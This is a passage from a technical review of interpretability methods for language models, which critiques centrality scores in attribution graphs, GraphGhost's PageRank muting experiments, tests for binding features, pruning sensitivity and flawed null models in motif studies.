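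This doesn't show that the two concepts are unusually separate. The researchers report about 10,400 graphs (four concepts times 26 layers times 100 prompts), which suggests that each concept had its own prompts. If so, some of the difference comes from comparing different texts. Palit and colleagues also describe the overlap between graphs for the same concept as low. And a graph traced from layer 5 can't contain features from layer 12, so some of the drop in overlap between early and late layers comes from how the graphs are traced.

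With fewer than 40 shared features, a researcher could ablate each one and measure the effect on both probes, without needing a centrality score to narrow the list. Palit and colleagues don't report this experiment for truthfulness and reasoning.

However, searching the shared features is a poor way to find most kinds of connection. Both graphs trace backwards, so a feature that appears in both is a common source of the two concepts. A binding feature receives input from both concepts, so it comes after them and may appear in neither graph. In a chain from concept A through M to concept B, M should appear in B's graph but not necessarily in A's. A better way to find M would be to remove A from the prompt and see which features in B's graph change.

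A feature shared by two graphs may not connect their concepts. One layer-0 feature appears in both the toxicity and sentiment graphs. Palit and colleagues describe it as a detector of expletives and slurs when discussing toxicity, but as a sign of film-review language when discussing sentiment. In the sentiment data, it is about equally active on positive and negative reviews, which suggests that it doesn't connect insults with negative opinions. The feature may have two unrelated meanings, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

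The other example is a layer-9 feature that raises the predicted probe score for truthfulness and lowers the one for reasoning. It activates on common English function words in texts on many subjects. Such a feature could influence both concepts without representing any idea that links them.

### A test for joining

Testing for a binding feature takes four versions of a prompt: one with neither concept, one with each concept alone, and one with both. Let m(a,b) be the feature's activation, where a and b are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The interaction is

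I = m(1,1) − m(1,0) − m(0,1) + m(0,0).

If the feature adds a fixed amount for each concept, the terms cancel and I is zero. The table gives four simple cases, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Feature | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(2a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
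| ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ReLU(a + b − 1) is a binding feature in the simplest sense because it activates only when both concepts are present, while ReLU(a + b) activates when either one is. But when both concepts are present, the two features have the same incoming edges, 1 from a and 1 from b, because the −1 is a bias and has no edge.

The two features have activations of 1 and 2, but their outgoing edges are also the same if each unit of the first feature's activation has twice as much effect on later nodes as each unit of the second's. The two attribution graphs then match edge for edge, so no centrality score calculated from the edges can distinguish the features.

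A researcher can better distinguish the two features by also using their activations. In a complete, unpruned graph, subtracting the sum of a feature's incoming edges from its activation gives its bias, which is 1 − 2 = −1 for the first feature and 2 − 2 = 0 for the second. Because the first feature's bias is −1, losing either concept would reduce its input to 0 and turn it off. This method finds candidates from a single graph with little computation, but it assumes that removing a concept from the prompt leaves all the other inputs unchanged. That is often false, so the researcher still needs to test the candidates on all four prompts.

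The last two rows show why the interaction alone isn't enough to identify a binding feature. Both have an interaction of 1, but ReLU(2a + b − 1) already responds to a without b and gets stronger when b is added, while ReLU(1 − a − b) is active only when both concepts are absent. A binding feature should also be clearly active on the prompt with both concepts and nearly inactive on the other three.

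For two distant concepts, such as volcanoes and violins, the four prompts could describe a volcano and a violin, a volcano and a ladder, a harbour and a violin, and a harbour and a ladder. The replacement words keep the length and grammar the same. The test would need several wordings, because a feature might respond to one particular phrase or to a quirk of the replacement words. The prompts should also call for combining the concepts, since the model may not need to connect two things that merely appear in the same sentence.

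Ameisen and colleagues did a much larger version of this test when they plotted arithmetic features over 10,000 sums. For ordinary text, the closest existing practice is probably in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the kind of method that Birardi and Paulo used. It measures features on prompts designed to isolate particular concepts, and classifies the features by how their activations vary between prompts. It does this to label features, but adding prompts that combine the concepts in controlled ways would make it possible to calculate interactions too.

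A feature can have a non-zero interaction without joining the two concepts itself, because a feature that only passes on the signal of an earlier joining feature also has one. Calculating I for a feature's input, before the threshold, can distinguish the two cases. For ReLU(a + b − 1), the inputs on the four prompts are −1, 0, 0 and 1, which give an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. The interaction first appears when the ReLU sets the −1 to zero, so this feature joins the concepts. For a feature that only passes on the result, the input already has an interaction of 1.

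The test so far only shows what activates a feature. A feature could detect a combination perfectly without affecting anything later, so one also has to intervene on it. Ablating it on the prompt with both concepts should weaken the later concept or the answer that depends on the combination. Setting it to the same activation on a prompt with only one concept should push the model towards that answer, if the feature is sufficient and not just necessary.

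One can also calculate the interaction for the answer's logit, with and without the feature. If, to use invented numbers, the interaction is 2.0 normally and 0.5 when the feature is ablated on all four prompts, ablation removes three quarters of it. If ablation removes none of it, near-duplicate features may be compensating, as they may have done when Alagbe and colleagues suppressed the analogy features one at a time. The next step would be to ablate all the features with the same activation pattern together, and compare the result with ablating random groups of equally active features from the same layers.

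## GraphGhost: central nodes that turn out to be spaces and full stops

An attribution graph describes a single output, so a feature that is important in one graph may not matter in others. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines the graphs for many outputs into one, ranks its nodes by in-degree and PageRank, and disables the top nodes to see whether the model's answers change. It doesn't use betweenness, but it is one of the few studies to test whether the most central nodes in attribution graphs matter to the model. The top nodes included spaces and full stops, which is a reason to be cautious about any centrality score.

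### Merging the graphs

The procedure starts with a question that the model answers by writing out its reasoning. Dai and colleagues make an attribution graph for the answer, using transcoders for each layer and the circuit-tracing method of Hanna and colleagues, and note which earlier tokens contributed to it. Some of those tokens are in the question, and the model wrote the others. They then make another graph for each contributing token that the model wrote. For example, a model that adds 1 + 2 + 3 might write 5 before it writes 6, so they make a graph to explain the 5. They repeat this until only tokens from the question are left.

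They then merge the graphs for different questions, typically 100 per dataset. The datasets cover maths word problems, logic and science, and the five models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In the merged graph, each node is a token at a particular layer, such as "the" at layer 20. An edge's weight is the number of times it occurs in the original graphs.

This discards much of what an attribution graph contains. A weak edge that occurs in fifty graphs outweighs a strong edge that occurs in ten, and an edge that suppresses its target counts the same as one that activates it. DDigimon explains in *Graph for LLM (2)*, a tutorial on the project's code, that a standard version would keep individual features as separate nodes and that the project leaves them out for simplicity. The node for "the" at layer 20 therefore stands for every feature active on any "the" at that layer, in any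 question.

As in a co-occurrence graph, a path in the merged graph may not exist in any single question. Many of these false paths probably run through common tokens such as "the", which would give those tokens high betweenness in this graph too.

### In-degree and PageRank

Dai and colleagues use in-degree, the number of edges that enter a node, to find places where a model merges information from several tokens. The idea comes from a toy experiment in which they trained a five-layer transformer to find routes through small networks. To get from node 4 to node 7 through node 5, the model appeared to combine 4 and 5 at its third layer into a representation of the link between them, which resembles what a binding feature does.

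In the merged graph, however, a node with a high in-degree needn't have many sources on any single question. It could receive two edges on each of a hundred questions and end up with almost two hundred sources. In-degree also tends to rise with depth, because later layers can receive edges from more layers. For Qwen3-0.6B on science questions, the in-degree of "the" is 26 at layer 1, 141 at layer 15 and 481 at layer 25. Across models, the tokens with the highest in-degree regularly include the space, the full stop and "the".

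PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, imagines a walker who moves around the graph at random. At each step, the walker follows an outgoing edge with probability q, often 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. The score of a node v is the share of time the walker spends there:

p(v) = (1 − q)/N + q · Σ p(u) · w(u→v) / w(u),

where N is the number of nodes, the sum runs over the nodes u with an edge to v, and w(u) is the total weight of the edges leaving u. If a node has no outgoing edges, the walker jumps. *Centralities in complex networks* (2021) explains that the jumps are there because a random walk on a directed network may not settle into a single long-run pattern without them.

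A node scores well on PageRank if many walks arrive at it, wherever they go next. Betweenness depends on the paths that continue to another node. Take a graph with a chain a→m→b and, separately, four nodes that each point to a hub h. With q = 0.85, and giving a node with no incoming edges a score of 1, the two measures are:

| Node | PageRank | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| m, in the middle of the chain | 1.85 | 1 |
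| b, at the end of the chain | 2.57 | 0 |
| h, the hub | 4.40 | 0 |

PageRank ranks m, the only intermediary, last of the three. It ranks b, the end of the chain, above m because b receives most of m's score.

Before calculating PageRank, GraphGhost reverses the edges that lead into output nodes, to find nodes that both receive signals from the input and influence the output. If b and h each have an edge to an output, reversing those edges raises b's score to 3.00 and h's to 4.83, while m's stays at 1.85. The change therefore raises the scores of nodes directly before the output, which are often in late layers. GraphGhost's method differs from reverse PageRank, which *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) defines as PageRank with every edge reversed. Reverse PageRank would be closer to the backward walk that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning.

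Betweenness wouldn't reliably avoid the hub either. Once b and h lead to the output, h has a betweenness of 4 in the original graph, while m and b each have 2. Only a score restricted to paths from a to the output excludes h.

In GraphGhost's ranking for maths word problems, the top 20 nodes for Qwen3-0.6B are all in the last six of its 28 layers, and the top 20 for Llama-8B are all in the last two of its 32. These nodes include the digit 0, colons, line breaks, "the" and "of". DDigimon notes that the ranking favours late layers and "seemingly meaningless" tokens.

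### Muting the top nodes

Dai and colleagues mute a node by setting the layer's activations to zero wherever the token appears. They muted the 20 top-ranked nodes one at a time and used another language model to judge whether the final answer had changed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures and leave out the most influential node in each group of ten.

| Model | Answers changed, ranks 1–10 | Answers changed, ranks 11–20 | Largest effect of one node | Ranks 1–10 without the largest | Ranks 11–20 without the largest |
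|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 97% | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 96% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% | 84% | 22% | 22% |

These are large effects for single nodes, although each node covers many features at many positions. Dai and colleagues conclude that PageRank identifies influential nodes, and the results for the two Qwen models lend some support to this. For Llama, the small difference between the groups comes almost entirely from one node.

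The comparison with ranks 11–20 is also the only one. Dai and colleagues muted no random nodes, and no nodes matched for how common the token is. (They did use a random baseline in a separate experiment on the question's wording. Keeping only the tokens that their graphs traced back to preserved the answers better than keeping random tokens, especially in maths.)

Matching for frequency matters because muting a common token disturbs the model more often. If each occurrence of a muted token had a 2% chance of changing the final answer, muting a token that appears 30 times would change about 45% of answers, while muting one that appears five times would change about 10%. Depth needs matching too, because in Qwen3-0.6B four of the top ten nodes are in the final layer, but only one of the next ten is. A fair test would compare each top node with others from the same layer whose tokens are equally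 common.

Another GraphGhost experiment keeps the token the same and varies the layer, muting the full stop at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B in turn. The model switched to another language most often when the muted layer had high in-degree. But those layers are mostly near the top of the model, so depth alone could explain the pattern.

*PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) describes a similar problem in chemistry. PageRank scores closely followed each molecule's number of connections, and the informative molecules were the ones whose scores departed from that pattern. The equivalent for GraphGhost would be to look for nodes that score higher than their frequency and layer predict, which requires a null model.

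### Why a space matters so much

The most influential node in all three models was a space in the final layer, probably because a separate space token often comes right before a number. In these models' vocabularies, a word usually includes the space before it, but a number doesn't. The model predicts the number's first digits from its final activations at that space, so muting the final layer there would interfere with much of the arithmetic.

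Dai and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. In one, the model is asked which two body systems would remove extra fluid from a person's lungs. With "the" muted at layer 20, it begins its explanation in English and then switches to Chinese. Dai and colleagues suggest that muting disrupts the English pathway and activates Chinese neurons with the same meaning. But each switch comes right after "the", where the model has to choose a noun, so muting may simply have interfered with that choice. Once Chinese characters were in the text, the model would naturally continue in Chinese.

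Muting "the" at the final layer had a cruder effect. The model kept repeating "the Sharper Information", again going wrong immediately after "the".

After a full stop, the model generates the start of the next sentence. In one problem there are 7 crayons in a drawer and 6 on a desk, and Sam adds 4 crayons and 8 scissors to the desk. The model originally counted the scissors, left out the 6 crayons and answered 19. With the full stop muted at layer 25, it began a sentence with "So", calculated that the desk had 10 crayons and correctly answered 17. In another problem, muting the full stop at layer 17 left the answer correct but changed "÷" to "/". Changing how one sentence begins can change all the reasoning that follows, so these results don't show that full stops represent scissors or division.

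A node can therefore be central and causally important without standing for any concept. It may be important because the model makes many different decisions at that position. A high centrality score and a successful ablation aren't enough to show that a node connects two concepts, because the space would pass both tests. Evidence that the node depends on the two concepts together would still be needed.

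This conclusion applies to GraphGhost's nodes and not necessarily to the features within them. A node's label identifies where its features are active, but not what they represent. Features active on function words can be quite specific. Birardi and Paulo describe one that is active on "is", "the" and "as", but mainly just before the word "capital", which it seems to promote. A node called "is" would combine this feature with others that promote different words.

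### Features that stay the same when the city changes

Individual features can also be influential for generic reasons. One way to find such features is to change the entity in the prompt, for example from Dallas to Oakland, and see which features remain. Birardi and Paulo count a feature as shared if it appears in the graphs for both prompts and their method puts it in the same supernode in both. They then calculate how much of the total influence on the output runs through shared features.

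| Question | Share of influence, all layers | Layers up to 5 | Layers from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 53% | 75% | 16% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 42% | 62% | 10% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 36% | 51% | 9% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 25% | 40% | 4% |

For the capital questions, about half of the influence runs through features that keep the same role whichever city the prompt names, rising to three quarters in early layers. Ranking features by influence will therefore tend to select many that have nothing to do with Dallas or Texas. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an earlier account of the method, gives an example. Seven layer-0 features most active on the word "is" carried 8.2% of the influence in a Dallas graph, and a group with the same name appeared in the Oakland graph.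 The author suggests that these features mark where an answer should go, but had not tested this by intervention.

Some features with specific labels also seem to be generic. Birardi and Paulo found 29 features that appear in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs under different names. Fifteen are labelled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four change from "Texas" to "California". A feature that is active in both graphs probably represents something broader, such as state capitals or US states, although Birardi and Paulo treat the changes as appropriate to the entity. Someone who looked only at the Dallas graph might mistake such a feature for the link between Dallas and Austin.

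This helps explain why amplifying the most influential features from the Dallas graph rarely made the model answer "Austin". Across all pairs of states, the most influential features redirected the model to the intended capital for only 4.2% of pairs, even when they had as much total influence as the labelled groups. Birardi and Paulo also tried to make the model name the founder of Facebook instead of the founder of Alibaba. Using the top one, three, five or ten features failed at every strength they tried, while using the full set of 67 produced "Mark Zuckerberg".

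Comparing two prompts is a quick way to screen high-scoring features. A feature that carries the effect of Dallas on Texas should weaken or disappear when Oakland replaces Dallas in the prompt, while a feature for "capital" should remain, even though the answer depends on it.

### Hubs in a model of cells

Features without a label raise a different problem, since they may represent something nobody has identified. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied this in Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of a single cell instead of text. Kendiukhov had previously traced only 30 features per layer, chosen from those that best matched known biology. The new study covered all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough.

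Kendiukhov set each feature to zero in 20 cells and measured the change in features at three later layers. A consistent change of more than half a standard deviation counted as an edge. This produced 1,393,850 edges, with a median of 284 per feature. Only 72 features, or 1.8%, had more than 1,000 edges, and the largest hub had 2,138.

Eight of the 20 largest hubs match no pathway in the standard biological databases. The earlier selection would have missed them, which is a good reason not to restrict a search to labelled features. But Kendiukhov overstates the result in saying that unannotated hubs dominate the graph, because about 46% of all features have no annotation and one would expect roughly nine in a random 20. The two largest hubs have labels, one for reducing gene expression and the other for a stage of cell division. Being a hub is therefore weak evidence about whether a feature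 has a known meaning.

Every edge comes from an ablation, so these hubs are causally important by construction, but they aren't necessarily intermediaries. The study counts each feature's effects on later layers and doesn't trace what activates it, so every feature has a betweenness of zero, as in the biology textbook's graph between two layers.

Kendiukhov also ablated eight sets of three features, mostly from the same biological pathway. Removing all three together had, on average, about 59% of the summed effect of removing each one separately. The combined effect exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no features that need several of these inputs at once.

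That conclusion doesn't follow, because a binding feature would produce this pattern. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 when two inputs are present and 0 when either is missing. Removing one input lowers the activation by 1, and so does removing both, so the combined effect is half the sum of the separate effects. A combined effect larger than the sum would suggest that each input can substitute for the other. We would also expect these results if the three features, which come from layers 0, 5 and 11, form a chain.

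## Ninety-nine attribution graphs: how construction and chance affect centrality

A feature can score highly just because of its position. In a chain of eleven features, each with an edge only to the next, the middle feature has five before it and five after it, so it lies between 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The second feature has one before it and nine after it, so it lies between only nine. If every feature also had a direct edge to every later one, every pair would be one step apart, and if all edges had the same length, all eleven scores would be zero.

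Before pruning, almost every feature in an attribution graph has a direct edge, however weak, to almost every feature in a later layer at the same token or a later one, because each feature writes to the residual stream and later features read from it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their corrected substitute for the model as a very large fully connected network. Unweighted betweenness in the unpruned graph would therefore be close to zero for every feature. In a pruned graph, a feature scores above zero only because pruning removed the direct edges that bypassed it.

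Lengths based on edge weights reduce this problem but don't remove it, because long routes are still much easier to bypass than short ones. Suppose every edge in the chain has a weight of 0.8 and each edge's length is −log of its weight. The product of the ten weights is about 0.107, so a direct edge of 0.11 from the first feature to the last is enough to bypass the nine features between them. A direct edge that skips only one feature needs a weight above 0.64.

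Position also matters when each layer has many features. If all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B had the same number of features, a feature in layer 13 would lie between 6.5 times as many pairs of earlier and later features as one in layer 2 (12 × 13 against 1 × 24). Real layers are unequal, so the peak may be elsewhere, but a single ranking of all features will still place those at some depths higher because of their position. Comparing features only within the same layer removes most of this effect. Counting only the paths from one chosen source to one chosen target does too, because every feature then has just one pair to lie between.

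### What pruning keeps

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" at four thresholds. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining nodes account for.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

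The 236-node graph has at most 27,730 pairs of nodes, and the 55-node graph has at most 1,485. Their raw scores aren't comparable unless divided by the number of pairs. Zhao and colleagues calculated the mean and maximum betweenness of each graph after pruning, so their figures may partly reflect how much of the graph was left.

Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary, and other researchers choose differently. The default keeps about 80% of the influence when pruning nodes and 98% when pruning edges. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% and 95%. Patel and colleagues used a node threshold of 70% in one experiment and 40% in others. Some graphs leave out features before pruning begins. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are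 hard to fit in memory.

These procedures all rank features by their influence on the output. They can therefore remove a feature that links two concepts in the middle of the model but has little effect on the next token, before anyone calculates its betweenness.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured how much the choice of threshold affects a graph's edges by pruning each graph in nine ways, for 50 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B. The edges of two prunings of the same graph had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. If the two pruned graphs are the same size, an index of 0.33 means that half of each graph's edges are missing from the other. Parekh deliberately chose contrasting settings, such as a strict limit on nodes with a loose one on edges, so graphs from ordinary settings probably differ less.

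The edges that survive are mostly strong. In a wider comparison of 25 settings, edges present in every version had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges present in only one. Betweenness that treats strong edges as short should therefore be more stable than betweenness that counts hops.

Parekh also tested whether the stable part of the graph affects the model's output. On 20 prompts, Parekh took the nodes on edges that survived every pruning and replaced their activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes, 1.6 for nodes matched for influence, and 34.2 for all the nodes in any version of the graph. The matched nodes' result is strange because Ameisen and colleagues found that influence predicts the effect of ablation, so these nodes may be a poor control. In a separate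 analysis, the correlation between stability and ablation effect was only 0.29. Stability is useful for discarding doubtful edges, but it is a weak predictor of how much the remaining ones matter.

### Missing, broken and repeated nodes

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so they can interrupt a path as well as start one. If a transcoder misses part of the step from Dallas to Texas, the missing part appears as an error node with no connection back to Dallas. Counting only paths that start at tokens keeps error nodes from adding to the score, but it can't restore the broken paths. Lindsey and colleagues report in their review that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

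The amount of error depends on the type of transcoder. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In the graph for this prompt, 39% of the influence traced back from the output ends at error nodes with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 63% with per-layer transcoders. Using all of the model's neurons as nodes would leave no error, but the graph would be enormous. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests smaller sets of neurons against transcoders on Gemma models. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders captured more of the influence than neurons did, but another common type of transcoder did not.

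The type of transcoder also changes how many features lie between the input and the output. For the Copenhagen analogy, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones, or about 1.3 and 2.7 features in between. Their average includes all paths, weighted by influence, and not just the shortest ones, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect on betweenness. Some of the extra features are near-copies of one another, as in the chain of Copenhagen features.

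Kamath and colleagues build graphs in which edges connect only adjacent layers. A path from layer 3 to layer 20 therefore passes through 16 intermediate features, even if the model only carries the same information forward. For the same model and prompt, a "Dallas" feature could thus have a score near zero in a graph with many direct edges and a high score in this kind of graph.

Their work also gives an example of a link that an ordinary attribution graph leaves out. Asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (large). An ordinary graph has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Kamath and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry this influence, and that features for "opposite" help determine where those heads attend. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in that role, the model began to offer synonyms of "petit"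 instead. The "opposite" features are essential to the connection between "small" and "large", but an ordinary graph has no edge for their effect on attention.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression is part of the reason the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features have no nodes in the graph because their activation is zero.

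A feature active on several tokens has several nodes, each with its own score. These nodes are all in the same layer, so no path can pass through two of them, and adding their scores gives a total for the feature that counts each path at most once. However, this total favours features active on many tokens, such as those for the general topic, while using only the highest score favours features active on one token. A repeated feature also affects the scores of other features, because paths can start at each of its nodes.

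### Rewired graphs

A null model can show whether a score is unusual for a graph of this kind. One makes many randomised versions of the graph, calculates the same statistic on each, and converts the real value into

Z = (real value − average of the random values) / standard deviation of the random values.

The meaning of a comparison with random graphs depends on which properties of the original graph they keep. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) tested artificial networks wired like a brain. These seemed better than random networks, but the advantage disappeared when each node in the random networks had the same number of incoming and outgoing connections as its counterpart in the brain-like network.

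The usual way to preserve every node's in-degree and out-degree is to swap the ends of edges. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a program that picks two edges, a→b and c→d, and replaces them with a→d and c→b. It rejects swaps that would duplicate an existing edge, and stops after making five times as many swaps as the graph has edges. The swaps can still change the paths a lot. In that study of a fly's brain, rewiring greatly shortened the routes from sensory neurons to the output neurons.

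In an attribution graph, such swaps can also create edges that run backwards. Suppose a is in layer 2, b in layer 5, c in layer 6 and d in layer 9. Swapping gives a possible edge, a→d, from layer 2 to layer 9, but also an impossible one, c→b, from layer 6 back to layer 5.

### Counting motifs in 99 graphs

In February 2026, an independent researcher analyzed 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. The study is exploratory, and forum moderators rejected the researcher's post about it. The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes and covered nine kinds of task, including arithmetic, code and factual recall. For each graph, the researcher counted how often each of the 16 ways to connect three nodes occurred, then compared the counts with those from 1,000 rewired versions of the graph. According to the post, the rewired versions kept every node's degrees and the order of the layers.

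Feedforward loops, in which A influences C both directly and through B, were more common in all 99 attribution graphs than in the rewired graphs, with an average Z of 25.7. Chains from A to B to C with no direct edge from A to C were more common in 97% of the attribution graphs, with an average Z of 19.8.

These two results can't both be right if the rewired graphs kept the degrees and the order. The number of two-step routes through a node is its number of incoming edges times its number of outgoing edges, so graphs with the same degrees have the same total number of these routes. When all edges run forwards, each route belongs to either one chain or one feedforward loop, so the two counts add up to that total. A surplus of feedforward loops would therefore require an equal shortage of chains.

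The post also reports that the real graphs had far fewer two-way links and closed cycles than the rewired ones. An attribution graph has neither, so the rewired graphs must have had some, which means the rewiring broke the order of the layers. Some of the two-step routes in the rewired graphs formed patterns that a real attribution graph can't contain, which left fewer to form chains and feedforward loops, so the real graphs look rich in both by comparison.

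The effect can be large. In a graph with 433 nodes and 31,265 edges, the upper ends of the study's ranges, randomly placed edges that must all run forwards would form, on average, about 2.3 times as many feedforward loops as edges that can point either way. The high Z-scores are therefore weak evidence that the model itself favours feedforward loops. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research funding and citations, describes a related problem. Its random graphs could contain cycles, and deleting edges to remove them may have left too few patterns in those graphs and inflated its Z-scores.

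The balance between feedforward loops and chains still strongly affects unweighted betweenness scores. When all edges have the same length, B gets credit for connecting A to C in a chain but not in a feedforward loop, where A also has a direct edge to C.

### Stable patterns and unstable rankings

The researcher also tested how much the results depend on graph construction by comparing profiles made up of each graph's 16 Z-scores. Pruning one graph at different thresholds gave profiles with cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.99. For 21 prompts on Claude Haiku, the overall similarity between profiles from graphs built with cross-layer transcoders and those built with per-layer transcoders was 0.981.

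These figures are only limited evidence that the profiles are stable across thresholds, because profiles for different kinds of task also had similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. Changing the threshold could therefore alter a profile as much as changing the task did. The faulty null model also makes all the profiles similar, because every attribution graph lacks the same backward patterns.

Even a perfectly stable motif profile wouldn't show that the ranking of nodes is stable, because motif counts ignore which node is which. If two features in the same layer swapped all their edges, every count would stay the same, but the features' betweenness scores would swap. The motif study has some evidence of instability at a finer level than the overall profile. Per-layer transcoders gave relatively more feedforward loops, and cross-layer transcoders gave slightly more chains. Prompts with unusually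 many feedforward loops under one type of transcoder didn't tend to have unusually many under the other (the rank correlation was about zero).

The study's Dallas example shows how a motif hub differs from a node with high betweenness. A "say a capital" feature in layer 14 was the end point of five feedforward loops, and the researcher called it a convergence hub. But these loops add nothing to the feature's betweenness, because they all end there. The strongest loop in the graph, with a weight of 46.3, connected the word "state" to two early features. The loop from a Texas and Austin feature to "say Austin" features had a weight of only 6.8. Yet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibiting the state features had hardly changed the answer, while inhibiting the Texas features had changed it completely. The motif study included no interventions.

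### A country signal that came from the graph

Another exploratory post from 2026, which the same forum rejected, shows what can go wrong when all the evidence comes from one graph. Its author wanted to know whether Gemma 2 2B organises cities by country. For each city the model might name next, the author listed how strongly each feature in the graph contributed to that city's logit. Similar lists have a cosine similarity near 1.

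The lists for six pairs of cities from the same country, each pair in a single graph, had an average similarity of 0.921. Lists for cities from different countries, in different graphs, averaged 0.029. The comparison changed both the country and the graph, so the gap could reflect the graph rather than a country signal. Two possible answers to the same prompt share its tokens, its intermediate features and its final activations, so their lists could be similar whatever the cities were.

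The author then made 14 graphs from varied prompts and compared the same city across graphs.

| | Same graph | Different graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Same city | not applicable | 0.019 |
| Different cities, same country | 0.921 | not reported |
| Different countries | not reported | 0.029 |

A city was no more similar to itself in another graph than to a city in another country. The author had committed three weeks earlier to dropping the claim if the average fell below 0.1, and dropped it. Comparing different countries in the same graph would have been a more direct test, but that figure is missing. If it were also about 0.9, the graph alone would explain the original result.

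These results don't show that Gemma has no features for countries, because the measure failed to detect even the same city in a different prompt and so could hardly have detected the same country. It may have failed partly because each graph included only 4,096 selected features, and different prompts activate different ones.

Birardi and Paulo found more consistency with another measure. For each of 97 entities, they wrote five versions of a question with the same answer and compared the features in the resulting graphs. The features overlapped more than expected by chance in all four kinds of question. Their activation patterns were also consistent, with stability scores above 0.90. These results are compatible with the failed country test, because a feature can appear in two graphs but contribute very different amounts to the output. Betweenness depends on the edges as well as the features,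 so it could change between prompts even if the features stay the same.

Ranking features by how consistently they score highly could favour generic early-layer features that respond to the wording of the question over more interesting ones. It may also miss some real concepts because the transcoder splits them into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

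### Stating the choices first

Neuroscientists have faced similar problems for two decades, because a map of brain connections also depends on how researchers define its nodes and edges. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper for an ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, proposes applying neuroscientists' methods to language models. It reports no experiments on transformers. It mainly recommends that researchers state what a graph represents, in a "graph contract", before they interpret any statistic.

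The contract specifies the nodes, the treatment of signs and directions, the prompts, the null model and the behaviour the graph should predict. If the method uses path lengths, the contract also has to specify how edge strengths are converted into distances. *A Path Already Walked* argues that without such a contract, claims about network structure mainly describe the researcher's preprocessing. That fits the cases here quite well, since pruning alone can determine whether an unweighted score is zero.

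The paper's list of suggested measures doesn't include betweenness. The nearest one for finding links between unrelated concepts may be participation, which measures how evenly a node's connections are spread across groups of nodes. In its standard form it is

P = 1 − Σ (share of the node's connections that go to each group)².

A feature with all its connections in one group scores 0, and one with half in each of two groups scores 0.5. This score measures bridging more directly than betweenness does, but it depends on stable groups. A feature for a common word could also easily connect to all of them.

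The contract can be adapted to betweenness. For the question about Dallas, it might look like this:

| Choice | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Nodes | active transcoder features at each token, with scores added across tokens |
| Source and target | the "Dallas" token and the "Austin" logit |
| Signs | absolute weights for finding paths, with the sign of each path reported |
| Edge length | −log of the weight, after dividing each node's inputs by their absolute sum |
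| Prompts | 20 pairs of city questions for exploring and another 20 for testing |
| Pruning | three settings, chosen in advance |
| Null model | 999 graphs rewired within pairs of layers |
| Prediction | how much of the effect of changing the city depends on the feature |

### Comparing rankings across rebuilt graphs

The procedure starts with the exploration prompts, building each graph at all three pruning settings. It ranks the features within each layer and gives a score of zero to any feature that pruning removed. Rank correlation and the number of shared top-ten features then measure how similar two rankings are. If each graph has 500 features, two random top tens would share 0.2 features on average, so an overlap of four or five would be meaningful.

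Prompts that reword the same question about Dallas should give similar centrality rankings. A feature that still ranks highly when Oakland replaces Dallas is probably generic.

Rebuilding the graph with another type of transcoder is harder because the two transcoders have different features, so one would have to match features that are active on the same texts or compare groups of features with the same meaning. Changing the target slightly is easier but a weaker test. When Palit and colleagues traced a concept from adjacent layers on the same prompt, the two graphs were too similar to count as independent confirmation, with a Jaccard index of about 0.9 from the early middle layers onwards.

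### A null model that keeps the layers

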